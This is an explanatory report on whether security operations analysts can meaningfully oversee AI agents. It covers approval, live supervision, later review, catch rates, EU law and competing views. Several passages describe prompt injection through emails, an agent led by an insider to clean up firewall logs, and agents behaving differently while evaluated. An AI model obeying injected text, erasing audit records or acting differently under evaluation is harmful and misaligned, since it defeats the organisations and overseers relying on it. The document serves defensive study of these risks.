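# Workforce readiness for overseeing AI agents in security operations teams

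## Security operations teams, their AI agents and what oversight means

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Banks, hospitals, power companies and government departments run their own SOC or pay an outside firm to run one. Until recently, people made nearly every judgement in a SOC, while software collected the records and ran the routine steps. AI agents now do a growing share of that work. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps with tools, such as searching logs or cutting a computer off from the network. Employers increasingly want analysts to supervise these agents instead of investigating themselves, and it is not obvious that the analysts are ready. Part of the difficulty is that "oversight" can mean anything from reading every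 request an agent makes before it goes through to glancing at a few finished cases the next morning.

### From log to alert to decision

Nearly every event on a company network, such as someone logging in, opening a file or connecting to an outside address, leaves a record. A security information and event management system, or SIEM, collects these records, puts them in a common format and compares them with detection rules. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners' reports of large companies whose SIEMs take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. When an event matches a rule, the SIEM raises an alert, a notice that something may be wrong. Other tools also raise alerts, including the monitoring software on each laptop and server. Most alerts prove harmless. In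 one large security operations center that the survey mentions, only about one in ten thousand was linked to a real attack.

The first step in handling an alert is triage, which means deciding whether to dismiss it, investigate it or pass it on. Investigation means gathering enough evidence to tell what happened, and containment means stopping the damage, such as by locking an account or isolating a laptop. Many security operations centers divide analysts into tiers along roughly these lines. In the scheme Ndichu and colleagues describe, tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders that no rule has flagged.

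The tiers leave out much of the job. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues list 29 SOC functions in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, from choosing which logs to collect to writing the report after an incident. They sorted the functions by the kind of thinking and the amount of attention each demands, and placed most among the tasks that need slow, deliberate reasoning. Few seemed easy to hand over completely. They based the sorting on their own judgement and expert review, and did not measure analysts at work.

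Automation in this field is older than language models. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) traces how SOCs added platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). These run playbooks, which are fixed scripts such as "if this alert arrives and this condition holds, do that". A playbook can act on live systems with hardly any human input, for example by blocking an address, isolating a computer or revoking someone's access. According to the paper, the weakness of playbooks is that they are rigid, so they miss attacks that follow a pattern the script's writer did not foresee.

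Analysts fill the gap with knowledge that nobody has written down. They have written procedures, called runbooks, but Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* that deciding on an alert also requires knowing which machines the business depends on, what its users are like and which regulations apply to it. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that the analysts themselves have trouble putting it into words. Researchers in an earlier project had to take jobs in SOCs and win their colleagues' trust before they could uncover it. An agent can read more logs in a minute than a person can in a day, so what a human supervisor adds will often come from knowing the organization.

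### One alert, followed through an agent

The fullest official description of agents is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote together. It describes an agent as a language model with external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a way of planning. People set the agent's goals and permissions, and within those limits it works without continuous human intervention. Some agents can create other agents to take on parts of a task.

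In a hypothetical case, a payroll clerk at a company in Manchester logs in from the office at 17:52. At 18:31, someone logs in to the clerk's email account from Warsaw. Nobody could travel that far in 39 minutes, so a rule in the SOC's SIEM raises an alert, and an AI agent starts working on it.

| Time | Agent action | What comes back | What a person could do here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:32 | Reads the alert and drafts a plan | Two logins, 39 minutes apart, in two countries | Change the plan or take over the alert |
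| 18:32 | Searches the account's logins for the past 30 days | All earlier ones came from Manchester and from one laptop; the Warsaw device is new | Ask for a longer period |
| 18:33 | Searches the record of login confirmations sent to the clerk's phone | Four refusals, then an acceptance, all within three minutes | Ring the clerk |
| 18:33 | Looks up the Warsaw address in a database of known threats | It belongs to a hosting company; no reports of abuse | Judge how much a clean record is worth |
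| 18:34 | Searches the mailbox for recent changes to its settings | A new rule forwards every message containing "invoice" to an outside address | Check who made the rule |
| 18:35 | Gives its verdict: an intruder controls the account | | Overrule the verdict |
| 18:35 | Proposes to end all open sessions and disable the account | | Approve, amend or refuse |
| 18:36 | Carries out the proposal | | Halt it or undo it |

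Each row is an agent action or a verdict. An agent action is a single step, whether a harmless search or a change to a live system, and a verdict is the agent's conclusion about the alert. When the agent passes either one to a person for a decision, analysts call it an escalation.

A playbook would have handled the same alert differently. Suppose its steps were to look up both addresses, end the sessions if either had a record of abuse, and otherwise send the alert to tier 1. Because the Warsaw address has a clean record, the playbook would have queued the alert, and the forwarding rule would have kept copying invoices until a person reviewed the alert. The agent found the rule because it based its later searches on earlier results, moving from the unfamiliar device to the phone confirmations and then to the mailbox.

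Companies buy agents for that freedom, but it also makes them hard to supervise. A security engineer can read a playbook before it runs and know every path it can take. With an agent, the engineer can decide in advance which tools it may use and which systems it may access, but cannot foresee every path its investigations will take. Albanese and colleagues point out that a language model may give different outputs for identical inputs, whereas analysts are used to tools that behave the same way every time. Trial runs help only partly, since agents may behave differently while being evaluated, as the six agencies warn. Teams therefore have to keep checking how an agent handles tasks such as investigating suspicious logins once it is in use.

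Unlike a script that compares two addresses, an agent that searches a mailbox reads the text of the emails, some of which an attacker may have written. The agencies give the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware, an attack known as prompt injection. In the Manchester case, an attacker might plant a message in the clerk's inbox that describes the Warsaw login as a planned test. An analyst reviewing the verdict would then have to check where each piece of evidence came from, as well as whether it supports the conclusion.

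The agent may also be wrong. Suppose its memory holds an old note saying that staff connect through a server in Warsaw, which the company closed last year. The agent finds the note at 18:32, concludes that the login is harmless and closes the alert without checking the mailbox. This mistake is worse than locking out an innocent clerk, and much harder to notice, because the agent has proposed no change to any system and so no one receives a request for approval.

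### Three places to put a person

Prior approval, usually called "human in the loop" in the industry, means that an action waits until a person allows it. In the Manchester case, the agent stops at 18:35 and an analyst receives the verdict, the evidence and the proposal. To decide well, the analyst has to retrace enough of the investigation to see whether an intruder really is the best explanation and whether the agent skipped anything. The analyst also has to consider the consequences of the proposed action. If tomorrow is payday and this clerk runs the payroll, disabling the account could leave the whole company unpaid, while ending the sessions and resetting the password would shut the intruder out just as well. An agent could not learn about the payroll from the login records. Delay helps the intruder, because the forwarding rule stays in place while the request sits unread.

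Under live supervision, or "human on the loop", the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. The agent now disables the account at 18:36 unless somebody intervenes. The analyst no longer delays the response, but has about a minute to spot the problem, probably on a screen that also shows several other investigations, and without any request to prompt a decision. The analyst therefore needs sustained attention and quick recognition. Live supervision works better for actions that can be reversed. An analyst who reacts two minutes late can re-enable a disabled account, but can do little about a laptop that the agent has already wiped.

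In later review, a person checks some or all of the agent's actions after the agent has taken them. For example, an analyst opens the closed case the next morning, calls the clerk and reads the evidence without time pressure. Of the three arrangements, this one allows the most thorough check but stops the least harm in the case under review. Reviewers need to be willing to reopen a case that looks finished. Later review is also the natural place to find the wrong dismissal with the old Warsaw note. Prior approval will miss that mistake if the SOC requires approval only for changes to systems, and a live supervisor would see nothing to distinguish that closed alert from any other.

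Later review depends on trustworthy records, and an agent with wide permissions can damage them. The six agencies describe a scenario in which a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has broad rights to change files. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a tool that a trusted agent relies on and acts under the agent's identity, so the audit logs look legitimate. A reviewer who read only the agent's own log would find nothing wrong.

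Few SOCs would need to choose one arrangement for all their tasks. The same agent might search logs freely, subject to later review, end sessions under live supervision, and need approval before disabling an account. Mohsin and colleagues propose a similar scheme with five levels, from manual work to full autonomy, depending on the task's complexity and risk. In a notice of 24 July 2026 on agents in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended elements of all three arrangements: approval points for higher-risk activities, live monitoring with a way to halt the agent, and the ability to review actions afterwards and reverse them where necessary.

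The industry's labels do not distinguish these jobs very well. In advice to individual users, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended a "human-in-the-loop" who would review, approve and monitor what an agent does. Those are three different tasks, done at different moments, and someone who is good at one may be poor at another. An employer who advertises for a "human in the loop" has not specified which of these tasks the person will do.

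Someone must also decide which actions need approval. Yaich and colleagues propose adding a thirtieth function to their list, "Agent Collaboration and Oversight", with one level for working alongside agents in real time and another for designing and configuring them. The second level is easy to forget, but a decision to let an agent close alerts without approval also determines which of its mistakes analysts will see.

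### When oversight is meaningful

Oversight is meaningful when the person has not only the right place in the workflow but also the knowledge, information, time and authority to correct the agent, and does correct a useful share of its mistakes.

In the Manchester case, knowledge includes knowing how intruders wear people down with repeated login requests, how language models go wrong, and when payday is. Information means the evidence itself, because a summary that reads "suspicious login, account compromised, confidence high" gives the analyst no basis for disagreeing. Time means long enough to open the mailbox record and think about it. Authority means the analyst's refusal stops the action. It also depends on how managers react, because an analyst whose manager complains about every unnecessary delay will soon stop causing delays, whatever the written procedure allows.

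An organisation can meet the conditions for oversight on paper even if its reviewers don't correct the agent's mistakes. The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of an agent's mistakes that a reviewer notices and corrects. If an agent gives 1,000 verdicts and 20 are wrong, a reviewer with a catch rate of 50% leaves 10 mistakes uncorrected. A reviewer who approves everything leaves all 20 and also creates a record of 1,000 human approvals. A manager may well take that record as evidence that the agent can safely have wider permissions.

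The catch rate can mislead on its own. A reviewer who rejected every verdict would catch all twenty mistakes but also reject 980 correct verdicts, so a SOC also needs to know how often reviewers overturn the agent when it is right. Some mistakes also matter more than others. Missing an intruder can harm a company far more than locking a clerk out of email for an hour. What counts as a "useful" share of mistakes caught therefore depends on what the agent may do and how much harm its errors cause. Calculating a catch rate also requires knowing which verdicts were wrong, and in daily work a SOC often does not know. It would have to reinvestigate a sample of cases from scratch, or plant errors and count how many the reviewers find.

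Two more invented analysts show why the standard needs all its parts. The first receives 400 approval requests in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each with no breaks, and approves them all unread. The catch rate is zero, even though the analyst is well qualified, has full authority to refuse, can see the evidence with one click, and is named on every action. A course on the weaknesses of language models might make the analyst more uneasy about what goes through, but it would not provide any more time to review each request.

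The second analyst is a senior investigator at an outside firm that monitors the Manchester company's systems overnight. She sees the agent preparing to disable the payroll clerk's account, knows what day it is, and has time to act. Her firm's contract lets her comment on the case, but only the client's IT manager, who is asleep, may halt the agent. She writes an accurate comment, and the agent disables the account. Since catching a mistake includes correcting it, her catch rate on this case is also zero. No training could have raised it, but changing one line of the contract to let her halt the agent could have.

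Even competent people do not reliably question a machine's output. The tendency to accept it without checking it enough is called automation bias. Albanese and colleagues describe how people and agents should work together, with the analyst treating the agent as an apprentice, weighing its suggestions, demanding evidence and refusing to trust it blindly. Automation bias makes it harder for analysts to work this way.

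### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act puts some of this standard into law for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market. According to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. The Act mostly does not specify at what point in the process a person must be involved. The exception is remote biometric identification, which requires a strict form of prior approval: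 in general, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Article 26(2) covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 sets a minimum time for each decision, although one could argue that "support" includes it, and neither requires anyone to measure whether overseers correct mistakes. A SOC could probably satisfy much of the wording with the analyst who approves 400 requests unread, provided that the analyst had the right training. A regulator would have some ground to object, because Article 14 includes the word "effectively". Assigning oversight to the investigator who may only comment is a clearer breach, since she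 lacks authority.

Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The regulation did not change the wording of the two oversight duties.

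Article 4, on AI literacy, applies more widely, to providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether high-risk or not. Legislators have weakened this provision. The earlier version required organisations to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since 27 July 2026, they must instead "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering people's experience and training and the setting in which they use the system. The new text adds that nobody has to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. The stated reason for the change was the burden on employers, especially smaller ones.

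A sentence in the preamble to the original Act largely determines which of these rules apply to a SOC agent. AI systems count as high-risk when they serve as safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity or water supply. That sentence, in Recital 55 of the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended to be used solely for cybersecurity. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not itself binding. However, the European Commission has taken the same position. In the examples that accompany its draft guidelines, on its *Critical Infrastructure* page, the Commission does not treat a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders as high-risk.

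An agent that investigates suspicious logins at an ordinary company, such as an insurer or a retailer, is not a safety component, so this category will not bring it under Articles 14 and 26, either now or in 2027. The literacy duty still applies in its softer form. Under the AI Act, such a company may therefore put almost anyone in charge of a SOC agent, as long as it does something to support that person's understanding of AI.

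Operators of power stations and waterworks have more reason for caution. The system in the Commission's example only alerts security staff, and it runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. An agent that can isolate computers does more than send alerts, and if some of those computers run pumps or switches, it is not separate from the control equipment either. The July amendments also provide that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's examples do not include an agent of this kind, but they do list as high-risk a system that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions such as shutdowns. A careful lawyer would not assume that the label "cybersecurity" settles whether an agent that can affect control equipment is high-risk.

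Government advice restricts what agents may do more than the law does. The six agencies' joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This is hard to apply in a SOC, where an agent is of little use unless it can search sensitive records, and where containment can interrupt a business. The Australian Signals Directorate was more positive in its July notice, describing agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and widen an agent's autonomy only as confidence grows. The notice calls for human approval of high-impact actions, but does not set out what the approver should know or how many approvals one person can reasonably give in a shift.

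## Three views on whether people can be made ready

There are three main views on how a SOC can supervise its agents properly. Supporters of the training view think people can learn to oversee agents and that a SOC should teach them. Supporters of the limits view think no course will enable a person to catch rare mistakes among hundreds of verdicts a day. Supporters of the redesign view want people to stop reading every verdict and instead set the agent's permissions, choose which cases need a person, and test the agent. Few writers hold one of these views and reject the other two, but the differences still matter to a manager who can afford only one of three options this year: a course for the analysts, more analysts, or engineering work that shortens the queue.

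### The training view

Most supporters of this view train, certify or employ security staff. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Analysts already judge uncertain evidence for a living, every time they triage an alert.
2. Checking an agent's verdict takes the same knowledge, plus some new knowledge of how agents fail.
3. Employers can say what that new knowledge is.
4. Instructors can teach it through practice, and examiners can test it.
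5. An employer who trains analysts and keeps the experienced ones will therefore have people who can supervise agents.

Gerhard Kessel, who has worked in security for more than 20 years, makes much of this case in *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform* (2026), published on the website of ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals. He expects analysts to become supervisors who validate outputs, handle unusual cases and tune the detection logic. ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, describes the same change in a statement from ISC2 (2026). He said that security roles are shifting towards validating findings and interpreting outputs, which makes mentoring and skills development essential at every level. The SANS Institute, a training company, expects analysts to become generalists who review and approve the work of several specialised agents. It expects them to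 need at least as much knowledge as before, because they must still be able to tell whether the AI was right.

The Manchester case makes the first two premises plausible. An analyst who has spent years working out whether a foreign login comes from an employee on holiday or an intruder has already practised most of the skills needed to review the agent's verdict. The analyst still has to learn how agents can go wrong, for example that one may rely on an old note in its memory or obey an instruction hidden in an email.

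The fullest list of the missing skills is in Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of companies that Cisco leads. Drawing on job advertisements in the G7 economies, it lists agent supervision, output validation, handling cases that automation cannot, and recognising prompt injection. It also divides the work of leading agents into three layers: using the tools fluently, deciding what an agent may touch and where it must stop for a person, and defining good results and measuring against that definition. The measuring has to continue because agents' behaviour drifts as models and tools change. Job advertisements show that employers want these skills, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can reliably tell who has them.

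Instructors have begun to teach people to oversee agents anyway. *Hands-on Agentic AI for digital forensics and incident response* (Lemon, 2026) describes a SANS workshop in Melbourne where participants direct an agent through a simulated investigation and approve or reject each finding before it enters the case. Cisco recommends exercises in which the agent is confidently wrong and the student has to object in writing to somebody senior, with marks for the reasoning as well as the answer. This is more useful than a lecture on automation bias, because real analysts also need the nerve to hold up a colleague's work.

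Some teams have already made the change. According to eSecurityPlanet's *Cisco Report Shows How AI Agents Are Changing Cybersecurity Jobs*, about 80 Cisco staff who used to run security tests themselves now operate agents that run them. This is encouraging, but these agents find weaknesses and demonstrate what an attacker could do with them, and a working demonstration is fairly easy to check. An agent's verdict that a login was harmless is harder to check because it comes with no such demonstration.

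Some evidence also suggests that experience changes how people supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of people using its programming agent. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often than newcomers did, but they also interrupted it more often. This is consistent with people learning what needs their attention, but the evidence is limited because the study did not establish whether the interruptions were the right ones.

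ISC2, SANS and Cisco all earn money from courses or exams, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but they openly acknowledge one difficulty. Kessel thinks that a SOC's safety depends on its senior people, who recognise patterns and remember past incidents in a way that models cannot match, and that companies are cutting these people to save money. Cisco points out that agents are taking over triage, the work that junior analysts used to learn judgement from. If judgement comes mainly from years of handling cases, a short course cannot teach it.

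The view also assumes that reviewers have time to use what they know, though its supporters seldom say so. Ian Molloy of IBM, a member of Cisco's expert panel, suggests that people without expertise may keep approving whatever an agent recommends. That is probably true, but a well-qualified analyst with 400 requests to review in a shift would do the same.

### The limits view

Supporters of the limits view start from that analyst:

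1. People cannot keep watching closely for something that almost never happens.
2. A useful agent is nearly always right, so its mistakes are rare, and its wrong verdicts read as fluently as its right ones.
3. Checking a verdict properly can take almost as long as reaching it, and the SOC bought the agent because it lacked that time.
4. At high volume, even a well-qualified reviewer will therefore let most mistakes through.
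5. The organisation will still count the reviewer's approval as a safeguard, and will blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

Much of the argument comes from three writers who were not discussing security operations. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the operators of automated process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this can make the remaining work harder. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing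 what they are. Security analysts can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

Her deeper objection is that the monitor cannot verify each of the computer's decisions as it happens. When engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to say why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". She added that operators lose skills they do not use, so someone who takes over in an emergency is out of practice just when the work demands more skill than usual.

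Supporters of training can reply that nobody can fully specify when to disable a payroll clerk's account, and that the analyst, unlike the agent, knows that tomorrow is payday. The agent also leaves a record that an analyst can study the next morning without having to keep pace with the agent. Bainbridge herself recommended training, including a short spell of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. She also wanted operators to learn general strategies for faults nobody had seen before, and suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. This reply refutes the claim that people can never usefully check a machine, but it applies much less to an analyst who has 72 seconds per request and so cannot read the record.

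*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who takes the blame when such arrangements fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By analogy, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation at that person's expense.

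One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the operators, misled by the readings they had, shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers reported human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about the blockages that started the trouble. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had a little over four minutes to understand what was happening. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly. American news coverage focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus already knew about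 the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

The analyst who approves 400 requests unread is in a similar position. The analyst's name is on every approval in the log, but the manager who set the workload and the vendor who built the agent may not appear there at all. The conditions that create this position seem to be common. In ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), a survey of security professionals who use AI, half said that human decision-makers ultimately answer for wrong outcomes at their organisation, and about a quarter said that their employers often expect them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the system produced it. These were separate questions, so the survey does not show how many people face both conditions.

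Elish's argument is limited as evidence about readiness because she chose famous accidents. A pilot who quietly catches a fault does not make the news, so her cases cannot show how often supervisors succeed. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall, and that the operator does not always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer.

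The best practical reply to Elish is to give responsibility to whoever has control. Cisco recommends that before an agent goes into use, it should have a named owner who can say what it can access, which of its actions are irreversible and who reviews its mistakes. This works if the owner is the person who set the agent's limits. If a company instead gives the title to the night-shift analyst, it only formalizes blaming the analyst for an agent someone else controls.

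The third writer, Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two flaws. People are generally unable to do the oversight the policies require. And because policymakers assume otherwise, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and for vendors and officials to escape responsibility for the results. Green still had the same concern in 2025, when the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* quoted him on how the people who review decisions to ban email accounts have many cases and a tight schedule. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises a similar worry about current US policy, in which a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard.

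Green's criticism also fits the EU's AI Act fairly well, since its oversight duties include no such test of whether overseers correct mistakes. But a policy's failure in a government office does not prove that a trained analyst with enough time would fail in a SOC. A SOC can measure how its reviewers perform, and Green's own proposal allows for such evidence. He would require agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and then to seek public approval. A SOC that could demonstrate a good catch rate would meet the first requirement. On this reading, Green puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on oversight, without proving that oversight is impossible.

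### The redesign view

Supporters of redesign mostly accept the limits on attention and draw a practical conclusion from them:

1. Attackers who use AI move too fast for a SOC to slow its agents down to human reading speed.
2. An approval covers one action, whereas a decision about permissions covers thousands.
3. Software enforces a limit as strictly at the end of a night shift as at the beginning.
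4. People can test an agent on cases whose answers they know, and can repeat the tests as the agent changes.
5. Human judgement is worth most where an action is irreversible, where the evidence is in dispute, or where the answer depends on knowing the organisation.
6. People should therefore set permissions, choose what comes to them for review and test the agent, and leave most individual actions unread.

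*Approval is not oversight*, a blog post by the software vendor Unless, argues that people learn to treat a stream of approval requests as a queue to clear. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports a milder version of this problem, in which users sometimes tune out repeated requests. In response, Anthropic added Plan Mode to its programming agent. The agent presents its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts, and the user can still step in later.

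Plan approval would transfer only partly to a SOC. In the Manchester case, the agent's first plan at 18:32 might have been to check the clerk's earlier logins and look up the Warsaw address. An analyst could reasonably have approved that plan and learned nothing about the forwarding rule, because the agent decided to search the mailbox only after seeing the phone confirmations. A containment plan is easier to judge in advance because it specifies the account, the steps and the consequences.

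The boldest forecasts come from companies that have a commercial interest in them because they sell agents or services built on agents. In *75 Percent Of SOC Roles Could Become 'Almost Entirely Agentic'* (Alspach, 2026), Nick Schneider, chief executive of the security company Arctic Wolf, said the company had analysed the bare minimum needed to operate a SOC. It found that agents could take over about 75% of the roles almost entirely, leaving people mainly to handle trust and interaction with customers. Arctic Wolf is developing a service that would record what each agent did and why, and let customers say where they want a person involved. The head of one of its long-standing resellers told Alspach that the 75% figure sounded realistic, but he has an interest in it too. Customers cannot learn from the forecast how many wrong verdicts the remaining people would catch, or whether they themselves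 would know where to ask for a person.

Other vendors offer more specific arguments. In SC Media UK's *SOC Skills*, Rob Demain, chief executive of the security firm e2e-assure, describes a "council" of models with different specialisms that check one another's work and pass disputes to an analyst. This would save analysts a lot of reading, provided that the models fail in different ways. If every model relied on the old note about the Warsaw server, they would all classify the login as harmless, and the analyst would never see it.

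Dropzone AI, which sells investigation agents, makes what may be the best vendor argument. Its survey, reported in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), found that security teams never investigate or validate 55% of their alerts. If that is roughly right, an agent's unread verdict should often be compared with an alert that nobody would have opened, and an agent that makes some mistakes may still leave the organisation safer. The argument is weaker for alerts that a competent analyst used to investigate. It also does not cover the new harm an agent can do by disabling accounts or wiping laptops.

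People who don't sell agents also support parts of this view. In *The AI SOC's Hardest Year*, an article for security managers, the college professor Addington (2026) argues that governance has replaced detection as the hard work of a SOC. The research firm Forrester argues in *CISOs Have Plenty Of Work To Do In An AI-Driven Future* that traditional controls cannot scale to hundreds of autonomous agents, and that companies must build in proof of correct outcomes from the start. Bainbridge anticipated one element of redesign in 1983. She wrote that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is less efficient.

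The main weakness of redesign is that it moves the difficult judgement earlier without removing it. Somebody still has to decide that an agent may close login alerts without a person reading them, and a mistake in that decision affects every such alert. Cisco describes a company that gives a triage agent broad permissions and the vendor's default limits, then discovers the problem only when a real attack that the agent had dismissed comes to light. Cisco prefers to try the agent on one limited category of alerts, compare it with human analysts, and widen its autonomy only if the evidence supports doing so. That is sensible, but it requires people who understand both attacks and agents, and Kessel's worry about losing senior staff applies especially to them.

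Some specialists also doubt that the agents are reliable enough to work unsupervised. Christopher Crowley, a SANS instructor who wrote the institute's 2026 survey of SOCs, told SC Media UK that generative AI is still too inconsistent for many SOC uses, though he finds it valuable for writing reports. Models are improving quickly, so this objection may not last. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes would still need limits, and reviewers would find its mistakes harder to notice because they would be rarer.

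### Common ground

Hardly anyone in this debate wants SOCs to do without agents. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of SANS, told Cyber Magazine (2026) that defenders who don't use them, however technically skilled, cannot match the speed of attackers who use AI. Elish says she is not arguing against automation.

The three camps also agree that a supervisor must understand the underlying work. Cisco gives the example that someone who cannot read a recording of network traffic cannot check a machine's reasoning about it. Bainbridge thought that people who learn such work only in a classroom, without practical exercises, would neither understand much nor remember it. None of the camps defends approving everything unread. Cisco borrows from redesign by recommending human checkpoints before irreversible actions, and supporters of redesign need trained people to decide where those checkpoints go.

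### Where they disagree

The views lead to different expectations on seven questions that evidence can help to answer.

| Question | Training view | Limits view | Redesign view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce? | People with the right skills | Attention | People able to set limits and test agents |
| What do credentials test? | Skills that carry over to supervising agents | Knowledge, which keeps nobody alert | Investigation more than designing oversight |
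| How much can one person review? | Enough, with practice and reasonable staffing | Far less than agents produce | Enough, once rules have shortened the queue |
| How often do people catch mistakes? | Often, if they know the subject | Seldom, when mistakes are rare and plausible | Often enough on well-chosen cases |
| Does training help? | Yes, and the benefit carries over to daily work | A little, and mostly in the classroom | Yes, especially for people who set rules and run tests |
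| Is selective review enough? | It helps, but skilled reviewers matter more | Only if few serious mistakes escape selection | Yes, with testing and spot checks |
| Do skills last? | Yes, with regular practice | No, because agents take the practice cases | Only if the SOC reserves some work for people |

The answers depend on one another. If one person can properly review only 50 verdicts in a shift and the agent produces 1,000, even excellent training leaves 950 without proper review. If people miss most mistakes even in a short queue because they believe the agent's confident explanations, a better-selected queue will not make human review effective either. And if skills fade within a few years, a SOC whose analysts learned the job before agents arrived could pass every test today but fail once their successors take over.

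The training view would be hard to defend if trained and untrained analysts had similar catch rates in realistic conditions, meaning a full shift, a normal workload and errors as rare as the agent's real ones. It would also be hard to defend if trained analysts caught more mistakes only by rejecting far more correct verdicts, or if certified analysts did no better than uncertified colleagues with the same experience. A high mark at the end of a course would not be enough to confirm the view, because students know the exercise contains mistakes.

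It would count against the limits view if reviewers handled hundreds of verdicts a day for several months, caught most of the rare errors that testers had planted, and seldom overturned the agent when it was right. Attention would then be less of an obstacle than Bainbridge's argument implies. A good result on 20 cases in a quiet room would not be enough, because the limits view concerns high volume. Elish's point about blame could still hold even if reviewers did well at high volume, because a company can treat a capable reviewer unfairly too.

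The redesign view depends mainly on whether the rules send analysts enough of the mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and that an analyst who skims them all catches 30% of the mistakes, or six. Now suppose that rules send the analyst only 100 verdicts, and that careful reading catches 80% of the mistakes among them. If those 100 verdicts include 15 of the 20 mistakes, the analyst catches 12, twice as many as by skimming. If they include only four, the analyst catches about three, half as many as by skimming. These numbers are invented, but a SOC could find its own by reinvestigating a random sample of the verdicts that its rules left unread. Frequent serious mistakes in that sample would count heavily against the view. So would evidence that agents pass their tests and then behave differently in live work, because people rely on those tests when they set the agents' permissions.

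## Whether the shortage is of people or of skills

A team has a staff shortage when it has too few people for its work, and a skills gap when its people lack abilities the work needs. Either can make oversight ineffective. An analyst who has never examined a mailbox's settings will not see why a forwarding rule matters, even on a quiet shift. One who understands the rule but has 400 requests to review, with 72 seconds for each, will not open the record. Hiring a second analyst to share the queue would double that time to 144 seconds, but it would not teach either of them how agents fail.

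Published surveys use "skills gap" and "skills shortage" inconsistently. In the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025), a "skills gap" means that people lack appropriate skills, and a "skills shortage" means that too few people are available for security jobs. ISC2 often writes "skills shortage" for what the UK report would call a "skills gap". Anyone who compares percentages from the two without checking the definitions may be comparing unfilled jobs with staff who lack skills.

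### The gap of 4.8 million

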